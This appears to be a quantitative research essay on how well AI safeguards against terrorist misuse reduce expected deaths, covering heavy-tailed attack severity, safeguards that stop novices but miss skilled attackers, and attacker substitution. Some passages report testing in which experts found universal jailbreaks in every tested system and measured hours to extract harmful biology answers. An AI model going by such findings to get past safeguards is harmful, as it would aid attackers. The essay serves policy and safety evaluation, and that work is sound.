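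Clauset and Gleditsch argued in 2012 that terrorism can't be mass-produced, because people have to conceive and plan each attack, and that even cyberterrorism would probably not scale up without advances in general artificial intelligence. AI systems have advanced a great deal since then. If they now take over some of the planning, small groups could attack as often as large ones used to, and λ would rise first. Under the three premises, a safeguard that brought λ back down would reduce expected deaths in proportion.

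### Attack and death totals since 1998

Worldwide totals give a rougher check on whether severity stays constant when the number of attacks changes. The MIPT database recorded 180 deadly attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, a twentyfold increase that came largely from Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Clauset and Woodard, the share that killed at least 10 people stayed roughly constant, at about 8 percent.

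Terrorist attacks and deaths later fell by similar proportions. START, the research centre at the University of Maryland that maintains the Global Terrorism Database, counted nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014, the peak year, and 8,473 in 2019. Attacks fell by 50 percent over that period and deaths by 54 percent, according to START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020). START also reported similar declines from one year to the next. Attacks fell by 9 percent and deaths by 10 percent from 2015 to 2016, and from 2018 to 2019 they fell by 14 and 13 percent.

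In individual countries, deaths often did not change in proportion to attacks. In Mali, attacks fell by 16 percent in 2019 while deaths rose by 41 percent, because six attacks each killed more than 30 people and no attack in earlier years had. In Burkina Faso, attacks rose by 127 percent and deaths by 587 percent, as the number of attacks with at least 10 deaths rose from two to 25. Chance explains some of this, since a country with a hundred or so attacks a year may have only a few severe ones. But an increase from two to 25 is too large for chance alone and suggests that the kind of attack changed.

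The worldwide mean also changes over longer periods. The Council on Foreign Relations puts it at around three deaths per attack in 2015 and fewer than two in 2021. The 5,582 deaths and 2,944 incidents in the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing* (2026) give a mean of 1.9 for 2025, compared with 2.5 in 2023.

These totals are consistent with rough proportionality when the numbers are large, but they aren't a test of uniform stopping, because the decline after 2014 didn't come from stopping a fixed share of attacks at random. START attributes most of it to less violence by the same groups that had driven the increase, above all the Islamic State and its affiliates.

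### The chance of another attack as large as 9/11

Expected deaths are one measure of the risk of large attacks. Another is the exceedance probability, the chance that at least one attack in a given period kills more than a stated number of people. This probability doesn't always fall in proportion to the number of attacks, even under uniform stopping.

Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance that at least one attack between 2012 and 2021 would kill 2,749 people or more. They used three scenarios for how common terrorism would be, rather than trying to predict it. In the optimistic scenario, deadly attacks return to their average for 1998 to 2002, about 400 a year. In the status quo scenario they stay at the 2007 level of about 2,000, and in the pessimistic one they rise to about 10,000. In all three, Clauset and Woodard assumed that 8.3 percent of deadly attacks kill at least 10 people.

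| Tail | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.117 | 0.461 | 0.944 |
| Stretched exponential | 0.072 | 0.306 | 0.823 |
| Log-normal | 0.043 | 0.193 | 0.643 |

Each column has five times as many attacks as the one before. Under the power law, the first fivefold increase roughly quadruples the probability, but the second only doubles it. The reason is that a probability can't exceed 1. As in the calculation by hand for 1968 to 2007, the chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11 is

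1 − e^(−nq)

where n is the number of severe attacks and q is the chance that any one of them is that large, about 1 in 2,600 with an alpha of 2.4. When nq is small, the result is almost equal to nq and therefore proportional to the number of attacks. When nq is large, the probability is already close to 1, and further attacks mostly add second and third catastrophes that it doesn't count. The three scenarios imply about 330, 1,650 and 8,270 severe attacks over the decade, so the expected number of attacks as large as 9/11 is 0.13, 0.64 and 3.2. The formula then gives probabilities of 0.12, 0.47 and 0.96, close to the forecasts in the table.

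The same formula shows what uniform stopping at 90 percent would do in each scenario.

| Deadly attacks a year | Chance over ten years without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Fall in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 percent | 1.3 percent | 89 percent |
| 2,000 | 47 percent | 6 percent | 87 percent |
| 10,000 | 96 percent | 27 percent | 72 percent |

The expected number of attacks as large as 9/11 falls by 90 percent in every row. In the last row, the exceedance probability makes the safeguard look less effective than it is, because it doesn't reflect the drop from about three catastrophes to a fraction of one. Using a shorter period mostly removes this problem. White points out that an 11 to 35 percent chance over 40 years is around 1 in 100,000 on any one day, and probabilities that small are almost exactly proportional to the number of attacks. AI-assisted attacks that kill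 thousands would presumably also be rare, so if the safeguard stops attacks uniformly, their exceedance probability should fall nearly as much as the number of attacks.

Mohler (2013), also commenting on the forecasts, noted that most of their spread comes from uncertainty about the number of attacks, and less from the choice of tail. Mohler fitted a model in which the attack rate drifts but tends back towards an average, and expected 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with at least 10 deaths over the decade. The status quo scenario fits that range best of the three.

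START's totals are hard to match exactly to one scenario, because they include attacks that killed nobody and use a broader definition of terrorism than the forecasts did. About 39 percent of the attacks in the Global Terrorism Database up to 2007 were deadly. If that share held, there were around 6,600 deadly attacks in 2014 and 3,300 in 2019, which is between the status quo and pessimistic scenarios.

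Counts of very deadly attacks suggest the same thing. START's *Country Reports on Terrorism* page lists 20 attacks that killed more than 100 people in 2014, 14 in 2015, and 10 in each of the next two years. The average of 13.5 a year is about twice what the status quo scenario implies, though these years include the peak. With an alpha of 2.4, about 1 in 100 attacks that kill more than 100 people would be at least as deadly as 9/11. The 54 attacks alone therefore imply about a 41 percent chance of at least one attack that deadly.

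No attack as large as 9/11 occurred in the forecast decade. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2024* (2024) describes the Hamas attack of October 2023 as the largest since 9/11. That ranking depends on definitions, since the Islamic State killed about 1,700 unarmed Iraqi cadets near Tikrit in June 2014, but both attacks fell well short of 2,749 deaths. Under the status quo scenario, the power law gave a 54 percent chance of a decade without an attack as large as 9/11, and the log-normal gave 81 percent, so the outcome fits both. It fits poorly only with the power law in the pessimistic scenario, which gave such a decade about a 6 percent chance.

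The forecasts may also be less certain than they appear. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran the bootstrap on artificial data with a known true probability. In two of six set-ups, intervals that should have contained the true probability 90 percent of the time did so only 64 and 71 percent of the time. In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defended simple tail models, arguing that more flexible ones can overfit the few largest attacks.

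### The largest attack of the year

An emergency planner deciding how large an attack to prepare for might want to know what death toll the year's deadliest attack will stay below in 99 years out of 100. This is the 99th percentile of the largest yearly attack, and we can calculate it from the power law.

Let λ be the number of severe attacks per year, those that kill at least x_min people. The expected number that kill more than x people is λ × (x / x_min)^(−a). If attacks occur at random, the chance that no attack in a year exceeds x is

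e^(−λ (x / x_min)^(−a))

Set this equal to the desired probability Q, for example 0.99, and solve for x:

x = x_min × (λ / (−ln Q))^(1/a)

For a given Q, a uniform safeguard changes only λ, so high percentiles scale as λ^(1/a). With a tail index of 1.4, a 90 percent fall in λ multiplies them by 0.1^(1/1.4) ≈ 0.19, a fall of about 81 percent. If there are 25 severe attacks a year before the safeguard and the tail starts at 10 deaths, the 99th percentile falls from about 2,660 deaths to about 510.

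The formula closely matches Mohler's figures for the largest attack in the whole record. For 994 severe attacks and an alpha of 2.4, Mohler put the 95th percentile at about 12,000 deaths and the 99th at about 37,000. With 994 in place of λ, the formula gives 11,500 and 37,000. With a tenth as many attacks, it gives 2,200 and 7,100.

The safeguard stops large attacks as well as it stops small ones. The number of attacks above any fixed size, whether 100 deaths or 10,000, falls by 90 percent. The percentile falls by 81 percent because it measures the change in size at a fixed probability. After the safeguard, the size that attacks exceed in one year out of 100 is one that they used to exceed about ten times as often. Under a power law with an index of 1.4, that size is about a fifth of the old one.

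| Tail index a | Fall in high percentiles of the largest yearly attack after 90 percent fewer attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 percent |
| 0.93 | 92 percent |
| 1.4 | 81 percent |
| 1.9 | 70 percent |
| 2.5 | 60 percent |

The percentiles fall by more when the tail is heavier, and when the tail index is below 1 they fall by a larger percentage than the number of attacks does. They fall by much less when the tail is light. For an exponential distribution that starts at 10 deaths and has a mean of 35, the same 90 percent reduction in attacks lowers the 99th percentile from about 205 deaths to 148, or 28 percent. A percentile that falls by less than the number of attacks is therefore not evidence of a heavy tail.

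The scaling also applies to the groups that Clauset and Gleditsch studied. If one group carries out ten times as many attacks as another, its deadliest attack should kill about five times as many people, even if the severity of both groups' attacks follows the same distribution. Clauset and Gleditsch found that groups with more attacks had somewhat deadlier worst attacks, but they warn that carrying out more attacks is enough to raise the maximum death toll. Someone who compared only the worst attacks might wrongly conclude that experienced groups are better at killing.

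All of these percentiles assume that one power law holds far beyond the largest attacks on record. Mohler doubts this and questions whether an attack with knives or firearms could kill 10,000 people. When Mohler gave bombings a separate, steeper tail above 80 deaths, the estimated chance of a bombing as large as 9/11 between 1968 and 2007 dropped from 37 percent to about 4 percent. However, only 43 bombings killed more than 80 people, and the evidence for the separate tail was weak (p = 0.07). If the upper tail is steeper, a 1-in-100-year attack is smaller to begin with, and a 90 percent cut in attacks reduces its size by less than 81 percent.

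## When a safeguard stops small attacks and misses large ones

The assumption that a safeguard stops small and large attacks at the same rate may not hold for AI. A safeguard may stop an amateur who gives up after a few refusals but miss an expert who keeps trying. The effect on expected deaths depends on how strongly the chance of stopping an attack varies with its severity.

### The covariance formula

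Let X be the number of people an attack would kill, and let r(X) be the chance that the safeguard stops an attack of that severity. Both apply only to attacks that would have succeeded without the safeguard, and E[·] is the average over those attacks.

An attack that would kill X people goes ahead with probability 1 − r(X), so the safeguard avoids r(X) × X deaths on average. Averaging this over all attacks and dividing by the mean severity gives

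fraction of deaths avoided = E[r × X] / E[X]

The covariance of two quantities measures whether they tend to be high together. Its definition is

Cov(r, X) = E[r × X] − E[r] × E[X]

Solving this for E[r × X] and substituting the result into the first equation gives

fraction of deaths avoided = E[r] + Cov(r, X) / E[X]

The first term, E[r], is the frequency measure, the fraction of attacks that the safeguard stops. The second term corrects for selective stopping. The covariance is negative if the safeguard is less likely to stop deadlier attacks, positive if it is more likely to stop them, and zero if it is equally likely to stop every attack. Dividing by the mean severity E[X] turns the covariance, which is in deaths, into a fraction of all expected deaths.

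A heavy tail can make the second term large even when r and X are only weakly related. The term equals the correlation between r and X, times the standard deviation of r, times the ratio of X's standard deviation to its mean. For deadly attacks in the MIPT database, that ratio is more than seven. Suppose a safeguard stops 90 percent of attacks, and its chance of stopping an attack has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of −0.2 with severity. With a ratio of seven, the second term is −0.2 × 0.2 × 7 = −0.28, so expected deaths fall by 62 percent instead of 90. If severity instead followed the exponential distribution described earlier, with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 25, expected deaths would fall by 87 percent.

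The correlation is undefined when X has infinite variance, as it does under a power law with a tail index of 1.4. The covariance is still finite, because r never exceeds 1, so r × X never exceeds X. The formula requires only that X have a finite mean, like the result for uniform stopping.

### Two invented safeguards

The following numbers are invented. In one century, novices carry out 98 attacks that kill 5 people each, and skilled attackers carry out two that kill 5,000 each. The total is 490 + 10,000 = 10,490 deaths, or about 105 per attack. Safeguard A stops 95 percent of the novice attacks and 10 percent of the skilled ones. Safeguard B stops none of the novice attacks and 50 percent of the skilled ones.

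| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped, on average | 93.3 | 1 |
| Deaths avoided, on average | 1,466 | 5,000 |
| Fraction of attacks stopped, E[r] | 93.3 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Correction, Cov(r, X) / E[X] | −79.3 percentage points | +46.7 percentage points |
| Fraction of deaths avoided | 14 percent | 48 percent |

B prevents more than three times as many deaths as A, even though A looks excellent and B nearly useless when judged by the number of attacks stopped. With A in place, about seven attacks remain, and they kill an average of 1,350 people each.

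A's stopping rate would look even better if developers measured it over all attempts. Most novices who try something ambitious would fail anyway, but each still counts as an attempt. The more of these novices there are, the closer A's overall rate gets to its 95 percent rate against novices.

With only two kinds of attacker, the correction takes a simpler form. It is the product of two differences:

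(skilled stopping rate − novice stopping rate) × (skilled share of deaths − skilled share of attacks)

For A, this is (0.10 − 0.95) × (0.953 − 0.02) = −0.79. The correction is zero if either difference is zero, so a real safeguard would resemble A only if skilled attackers cause a much larger share of the deaths than of the attacks and the safeguard stops them much less often than it stops novices. The next table shows the fraction of deaths avoided by a safeguard that stops 95 percent of novice attacks, for different values of the other two numbers.

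| Skilled attackers' share of deaths | Safeguard stops 10 percent of skilled attacks | Stops 50 percent | Stops 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 78 percent | 86 percent | 94 percent |
| 60 percent | 44 percent | 68 percent | 92 percent |
| 95 percent | 14 percent | 52 percent | 90 percent |

If a safeguard works badly against skilled attackers, the fraction of deaths it prevents depends largely on the share of deaths those attackers cause. That share hardly matters if the safeguard works almost as well against them as against novices.

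### Who could carry out the deadliest attacks

For terrorism as a whole, the evidence that skill makes attacks deadlier is weak. Clauset and Gleditsch found no relationship between the severity of attacks and a group's size or experience, though they did not measure technical skill. The September 11 attackers needed money, planning and flying lessons but no advanced science. The argument that skilled attackers account for most expected deaths applies mainly to biological attacks, where one release could in principle kill far more people than any bomb.

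The best-known model of who would carry out such an attack is in *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020). It treats an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. An actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from almost zero to almost one, and the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances for each step. Sandberg and Nelson find that if an attack does occur, a powerful actor probably carried it out. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

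A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10,000 individuals, 100 trained groups and one very capable organisation each attempt one attack. The chance of completing any one step is 10 percent for each individual, 50 percent for each group and 95 percent for the organisation.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, individuals | Trained groups | Capable organisation | Individuals' share |
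|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.70 | Under 0.1 percent |
| 4 | 1 | 6.3 | 0.81 | 12 percent |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 0.90 | 79 percent |

Each added step cuts the individuals' successes by a factor of ten but the capable organisation's by only 5 percent. With seven steps, the individuals' advantage in numbers is far too small to make up for the difference.

The model only describes who succeeds, so it doesn't by itself show that skilled attackers kill more people per attack. To show that, we also have to assume that the deadliest attacks take more steps, or harder ones, than ordinary attacks. This seems plausible, since a deliberate pandemic would take many steps, while a knife attack takes very few and novices would carry out most knife attacks. Across all kinds of attack, skilled actors would then account for a small share of attacks but a large share of deaths, as in the invented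 example.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could cause a global biological catastrophe. Montague says the main obstacle is finding out how a new agent would spread in the real world, which nobody can calculate in advance and which takes repeated, expensive testing. Montague concludes that controls on access to biotechnology do little good, because they mainly stop people who were never a serious threat, and recommends intelligence work to detect large programmes instead. If the same reasoning applies to AI systems, a safeguard that stops only novices would have almost no effect on the largest possible attacks.

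Montague presents this as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, but attributes to them a broader claim than they made. They found that disgruntled students and amateur biologists make up most of the danger only when the chain of steps is short. They also found that when the steps are unequally difficult, the hardest one mainly limits an actor, and Montague's argument is an extreme case of this. The argument is weakest on how hard that step is. Montague says it is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, but reasons from general principles because there are no data. The argument also covers only novel agents. Montague considers known agents dangerous too, but less so because health authorities would know how to respond.

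#### What past attackers achieved

Case histories fit the view that the largest attacks are hard to carry out, although they include no successful attack of that size. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) examines groups that wanted to destroy humanity or civilisation and concludes that their ambition has "vastly outweighed their capability". The cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, wanted to bring about an apocalyptic war. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device to cause earthquakes, but its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people.

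Kallenborn and Ackerman think an attack that threatened humanity would currently take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with state support. An individual would find it much harder than a group, but most members of a group would have to share the wish to destroy the world, and few ideologies lead people to it. Kallenborn and Ackerman call their assessment preliminary. They also describe attacks that would need much less skill, such as sabotaging a mission to deflect an asteroid, but these would be catastrophic only in very unusual circumstances.

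Other cases suggest that more skilled attackers don't always kill more people. The US Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist with access to a specialised laboratory, sent the anthrax letters of 2001 alone. The letters killed five people, as many as each novice attack in the invented example. *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview with the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, gives one reason an expert's attack may be small, which is that its impact depends on what the attacker is trying to achieve.

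Even large organisations with many trained people and big budgets have often failed to develop effective bioweapons. Eukaryote Writes Blog summarises a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and on Aum Shinrikyo's. All of them spent heavily and gained little militarily, partly because secrecy forced managers to rely on results they couldn't check.

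If even Aum Shinrikyo couldn't carry out a very deadly biological attack, anyone who does will probably be more capable, which supports the view that skilled attackers cause most of the deaths in the largest attacks. But perhaps hardly anyone can do it, in which case biological attacks contribute few expected deaths and novices account for a larger share of the total than it seems. There have been too few programmes to tell which interpretation is right.

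### Whether safeguards miss skilled attackers

A safeguard can fail to prevent a skilled attack because the attacker evades it or doesn't need the AI system. There is better evidence for evasion.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two years of testing by the Institute. The Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to get harmful answers about biology from one leading system, but more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get them from another released six months later. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer.

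These results suggest that the stronger safeguard would delay a determined expert by a working day but might stop most novices, much as Safeguard A does. But the testers were experts in breaking safeguards, and carrying out a biological attack takes very different skills. Someone with one set of skills may lack the other. The difference in stopping rates will be large only if the most dangerous attackers have both, or work in a team that does. The tests also ended when the model gave harmful answers, so they don't measure what share of skilled attacks the safeguard would stop. Some attackers would give up within seven hours, and a developer might notice others and ban them.

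The difference also depends on how strong the safeguard is. The two rates are close together when a safeguard is so weak that it stops hardly anyone, skilled or not, or so strong that it stops almost everyone. The difference is largest when the safeguard is hard for novices to evade but feasible for experts. Some systems still have safeguards so weak that even a novice could get past them. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that some safeguards are robust while testers can defeat others quickly and cheaply, and that the same company's model may be better protected in one domain than in another.

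It is harder to establish whether skilled attackers need AI less. Developers' safety policies are one source, though they contain expectations rather than measurements. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker in the policies of twelve developers. Google DeepMind expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most from AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy distinguishes individuals or groups with basic technical training from expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and associates the expert teams with novel weapons. In February 2026, however, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programmes with moderate resources, so skilled actors may also gain from AI.

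Zhang's main criticism is that most of these descriptions are too vague to test. Policies mention "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" actors without defining them, and several don't describe an attacker at all. Without an agreed definition of a skilled attacker, developers can't report separate stopping rates for skilled and unskilled ones, and the correction in the formula remains unknown.

Murray and colleagues estimated how much AI helps cyberattackers in nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. Their estimates come from human experts and language models simulating them. In seven scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage, but neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. This counts against a general rule that skilled attackers don't need AI. However, the estimates are very uncertain, and they measure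 economic damage, which may not vary with skill the way deaths do.

The measured effect of a safeguard also depends on which deaths we include. Suppose neither skilled attacker in the invented example needs AI, so no safeguard can stop them. A safeguard that stops 95 percent of the novice attacks then reduces total deaths by only 4 percent. But if the novices do need AI, then AI accounts for only the 490 deaths they cause, and the safeguard prevents 95 percent of those. A government trying to reduce deaths from terrorism would be disappointed with this safeguard, while a developer responsible only for the harm its model adds could be satisfied. The harm a developer's model adds is commonly called marginal risk, which Zhang describes as the extent to which a model increases risk beyond what people could already do. Skilled attackers add to marginal risk only if AI makes their attacks deadlier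 or more likely to succeed.

A single stopping rate for everyone would hide all of this. Anterola and colleagues make a similar simplification in their risk model. When access to an AI system becomes more restricted, they multiply the harm from every kind of AI-assisted attack by the same factor. Their more general equation has a separate factor for each kind of attack, so it could represent a safeguard that works worse against experts.

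### The case for stopping novices

Stopping novices might reduce expected deaths much more than Safeguard A does, for two reasons. The death toll of an epidemic may depend more on the pathogen than on the attacker's skill. AI may also let novices attempt attacks that only experts could carry out before.

#### When the pathogen sets the toll

Kallenborn and Ackerman regard biological weapons as the only existing weapons that could let a small group threaten humanity directly, because a contagious agent spreads by itself. The death toll then depends on the disease, people's immunity and behaviour, and how quickly governments respond.

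Montague's own argument supports this point. Montague estimates that at least 99 percent of how an agent spreads depends on its environment rather than on the agent itself, and concludes that an attacker without large resources can't design something that will spread. The estimate also implies that two attackers who released the same agent could expect similar death tolls, even if one had a doctorate and the other had followed instructions.

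If severity doesn't depend on skill among successful biological attacks, the covariance within that group is zero, and a 93 percent fall in those attacks prevents 93 percent of the expected deaths from them. Skilled attackers might still carry out most of these attacks, as in the model by Sandberg and Nelson. But then a safeguard that missed skilled attackers would stop few biological attacks, and a count of those attacks would show the problem. Safeguard A's figure is misleading because it counts small and large attacks together.

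This holds only if skill doesn't affect which agent the attacker uses. If experts can obtain or create deadlier agents than novices can, skill does affect the death toll.

#### When AI gives novices new abilities

The invented example assumes that every novice attack kills 5 people. Suppose that AI help allows just one of the 98 to kill 5,000 instead.

| Novice attacks that kill 5,000 | Total deaths without a safeguard | Deaths avoided by A | Deaths avoided by B |
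|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,490 | 14 percent | 48 percent |
| One | 15,485 | 40 percent | 32 percent |
| Four | 30,470 | 67 percent | 16 percent |

One such attack in a century is enough to make A the better safeguard. The number of attacks and the fraction each safeguard stops are the same in every row. A's 93 percent still overstates its effect on deaths, but the overstatement shrinks as more novices become able to carry out large attacks.

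Several experiments suggest that AI gives novices new abilities. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, non-experts who used leading models to write instructions for a difficult virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, presumably at the conventional 95 percent level. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search.

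A feasible plan can still fail in the laboratory. Endy compares laboratory work to a trade that people learn through something like apprenticeship, and says that having a recipe for a soufflé doesn't mean you can bake one. AI may supply some of this skill, which scholars call tacit knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the best models gave much better advice on failed laboratory experiments than human experts did, and that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. It also reports that novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But its summary gives no success rates, and persistent people may both ask the model more questions and do better regardless of its help.

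Technology other than language models is also reducing the skill that biology requires. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention an international competition in which school and university students now do work that once required experienced laboratory staff. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, judge that ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins, could make four steps easier in a seven-step version of the chain. They call these judgements subjective, and cite some researchers who expect AI tools to help attackers significantly and others who consider this unlikely.

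Making a step easier has almost the same effect as removing it. In the earlier example, 10,000 individuals each have a 10 percent chance at each of seven steps. If AI raises that chance to 90 percent at four of the steps, their expected number of successes rises from 0.001 to about 6.6. Their share of all successes rises from under 0.1 percent to about 37 percent, even if the same help raises the trained groups' chance at those steps to 95 percent and the capable organisation's to 99 percent.

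That result depends heavily on the three steps that AI doesn't make easier. If an individual has only a 1 in 100,000 chance at one of them, instead of 1 in 10, the expected number of successes drops from 6.6 to 0.0007. The chance of completing the whole chain can't be higher than the chance of completing its hardest step. Montague says AI can't remove that step, because a lack of real-world data limits it and more computing power wouldn't supply that data. If Montague is right, AI could help novices a great deal with the other steps and still leave the largest attacks to well-resourced organisations.

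### When each view holds

If the deadliest attacks include at least one step that novices can't complete even with AI help, skilled attackers account for most expected deaths. Safeguards can then stop nearly all novices without much reducing the risk of the deadliest attacks. A safeguard that stops few attacks could prevent more expected deaths if skilled attackers need AI for some part of their work and the safeguard can keep them from getting that help.

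Novices can account for much of the tail if AI makes the hardest step feasible for them and the death toll depends mainly on the pathogen. This can be true even if each novice has a tiny chance of success, because there are so many of them. Stopping them would then prevent a large share of expected deaths, and a frequency measure would be a reasonable guide as long as it counted biological attacks separately from small conventional ones.

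Novices might also gain the ability to cause local outbreaks while only experts could cause a pandemic. Stopping novices would then save many lives in most years but do little to prevent the worst attacks.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for the earlier steps of the chain, where AI clearly helps people with little training. It is weakest for the hardest steps, where Montague's argument is theoretical and laboratory studies with novices test only part of what an attacker would have to do. Skilled attackers could therefore account for anywhere from a minority of expected deaths to nearly all of them. A safeguard that stops 95 percent of novice attacks and 10 percent of skilled ones would reduce expected deaths by 78 percent if skilled attackers would otherwise cause 20 percent of them, but by only 14 percent if they would cause 95 percent.

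## How attackers respond to safeguards

The calculations so far remove a stopped attack from the total, as if the person behind it did nothing afterwards. But that person can make another plan. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), an economic review, describes game theory models in which a government chooses its defences and terrorists then choose their attacks in response. Defences make an attack take more resources or make it less likely to succeed. Both effects give attackers a reason to change their plans, so the remaining attacks may differ from those that would have happened without the safeguard.

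### Four responses

Some attackers give up. The mean severity of the remaining attacks stays about the same if the people who quit would have killed about as many as those who carry on. It rises if the attackers who quit, being the least committed, were also planning the smallest attacks, which seems likely. Even then, expected deaths fall, because there are fewer attacks and the remaining ones are no deadlier than before.

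Some attackers switch to another method or target, which criminologists call displacement and economists call substitution. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to firms with scarce resources. If one type of attack starts to require more resources, they carry out more of a similar type. Switching can raise or lower mean severity. Someone who can't get help with a pathogen and uses a knife instead will kill fewer people than planned, but a group that plants a bomb instead of taking hostages may kill more.

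An attacker can also keep the plan and look for help elsewhere, for example from another AI model. If the substitute is just as good, neither the number of attacks nor their severity changes, even though the first developer records a stopped attempt. A worse substitute makes attacks smaller or more likely to fail. Mean severity usually falls as a result, but it could rise if only skilled attackers can manage with the worse tool and they plan deadlier attacks.

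Finally, a group may make fewer attempts and put more money, people and time into each. Of the four responses, this one most clearly raises mean severity, and it can cancel a safeguard's entire benefit.

### Half as many attacks, each twice as deadly

Suppose there are 25 severe attacks a year, and their death tolls follow the power-law tail used earlier, which starts at 10 deaths and has a tail index of 1.4. A new safeguard leads attackers to make half as many attempts but prepare each one more thoroughly, so each attack kills twice as many people.

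| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Severe attacks per year | 25 | 12.5 |
| Mean deaths per attack | 35 | 70 |
| Expected deaths per year | 875 | 875 |
| Attacks that kill at least 1,000 people | One in 25 years | One in 19 years |

If a safeguard cuts the number of attacks by 50 percent but the mean severity of the remaining attacks doubles, expected deaths don't change. In general, if a safeguard cuts attacks by a fraction c, mean severity has to rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − c) to cancel the benefit. Canceling a 90 percent cut would take a tenfold increase, which is much harder to imagine than a doubling.

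In the last row, very large attacks become more frequent even though expected deaths per year stay the same. Halving the number of attacks halves the frequency of those above any given size. Doubling every death toll multiplies that frequency by 2^a, where a is the tail index, because an attack that now kills 1,000 people would previously have killed 500. Together, the two changes multiply the frequency by 2^(a−1), which is a 32 percent increase for a tail index of 1.4.

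Preparing for longer may still reduce the number of deaths attackers can expect to cause, since plots can fail along the way. In the planning model of Clauset and colleagues, each extra month doubles the potential death toll but 62 percent of the remaining plots fail, so one more month multiplies a plot's expected deaths by 2 × 0.38 = 0.76, a drop of 24 percent. If only 40 percent of plots failed each month, perhaps because the attackers worked alone and left the police little to find, the factor would be 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and longer preparation would increase expected deaths.

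### Metal detectors and fortified embassies

The best-known evidence on substitution comes from *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993), which evaluates six policies using quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988. The paper uses vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each kind of attack from recent numbers of every kind, so it can detect whether one kind tends to rise when another falls. It also uses intervention analysis, which adds a variable that changes from 0 to 1 when a policy begins. The coefficient on that variable estimates how much the policy changed the number of attacks.

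Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, and incidents involving diplomats fell too. But there were more assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and the people inside. In the long run, fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations. The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

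CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports*, a US Justice Department profile, reports pooled results from Lum, Kennedy and Sherley's review of five airport security studies. Hijackings fell by about 6.25 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8. The security measures had no statistically significant effect on the two combined. Other attacks seem to have replaced hijackings about one for one. However, the evidence is weaker than it would be from five independent studies, because four of them used data from between 1968 and 1988 and so analysed largely the same attacks.

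These measures also count attacks. An assassination kills at least one person by definition, while a hijacking can end with everyone alive, so replacing hijackings with assassinations could increase deaths even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. But it could also make very deadly attacks rarer, because a hijacked aircraft may carry hundreds of people. The deadliest attack in the MIPT database began with hijackings, 28 years after American airports installed metal detectors. A defence that replaced some potential mass-casualty hijackings with assassinations might make the typical attack deadlier and still reduce expected deaths. We can't determine whether this happened from counts of attacks by type.

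Enders and Sandler studied the severity of attacks in *Is Transnational Terrorism Becoming More Threatening?* (2000), using data from 1970 to 1996 and separating incidents with deaths or injuries from those without. In an article by the US National Science Foundation, Sandler says the time-series work confirmed that terrorism became deadlier after the Cold War. He also thinks that attackers who bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more human suffering.

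We would expect that pattern if safeguards pushed attackers towards deadlier attacks. However, Sandler attributes the increased deadliness to a new kind of terrorism by religious groups and amateurs. If the attackers changed, attacks could have become deadlier even if nobody was responding to airport or embassy security. It is hard to separate the two explanations using a trend over a quarter of a century.

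### Evidence that displacement is partial

Later research on protected targets is more encouraging. Hsu and McDowall examined attacks from 1970 to 2001 to see whether stronger security leads terrorists to use more force. They found that attacks on aviation and American diplomatic targets did not become deadlier after security improved, according to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017). But the study counted attacks with at least one casualty other than the terrorists, so an attack that injured one person counted the same as one that killed 300. The study could therefore have missed a change confined to the largest attacks.

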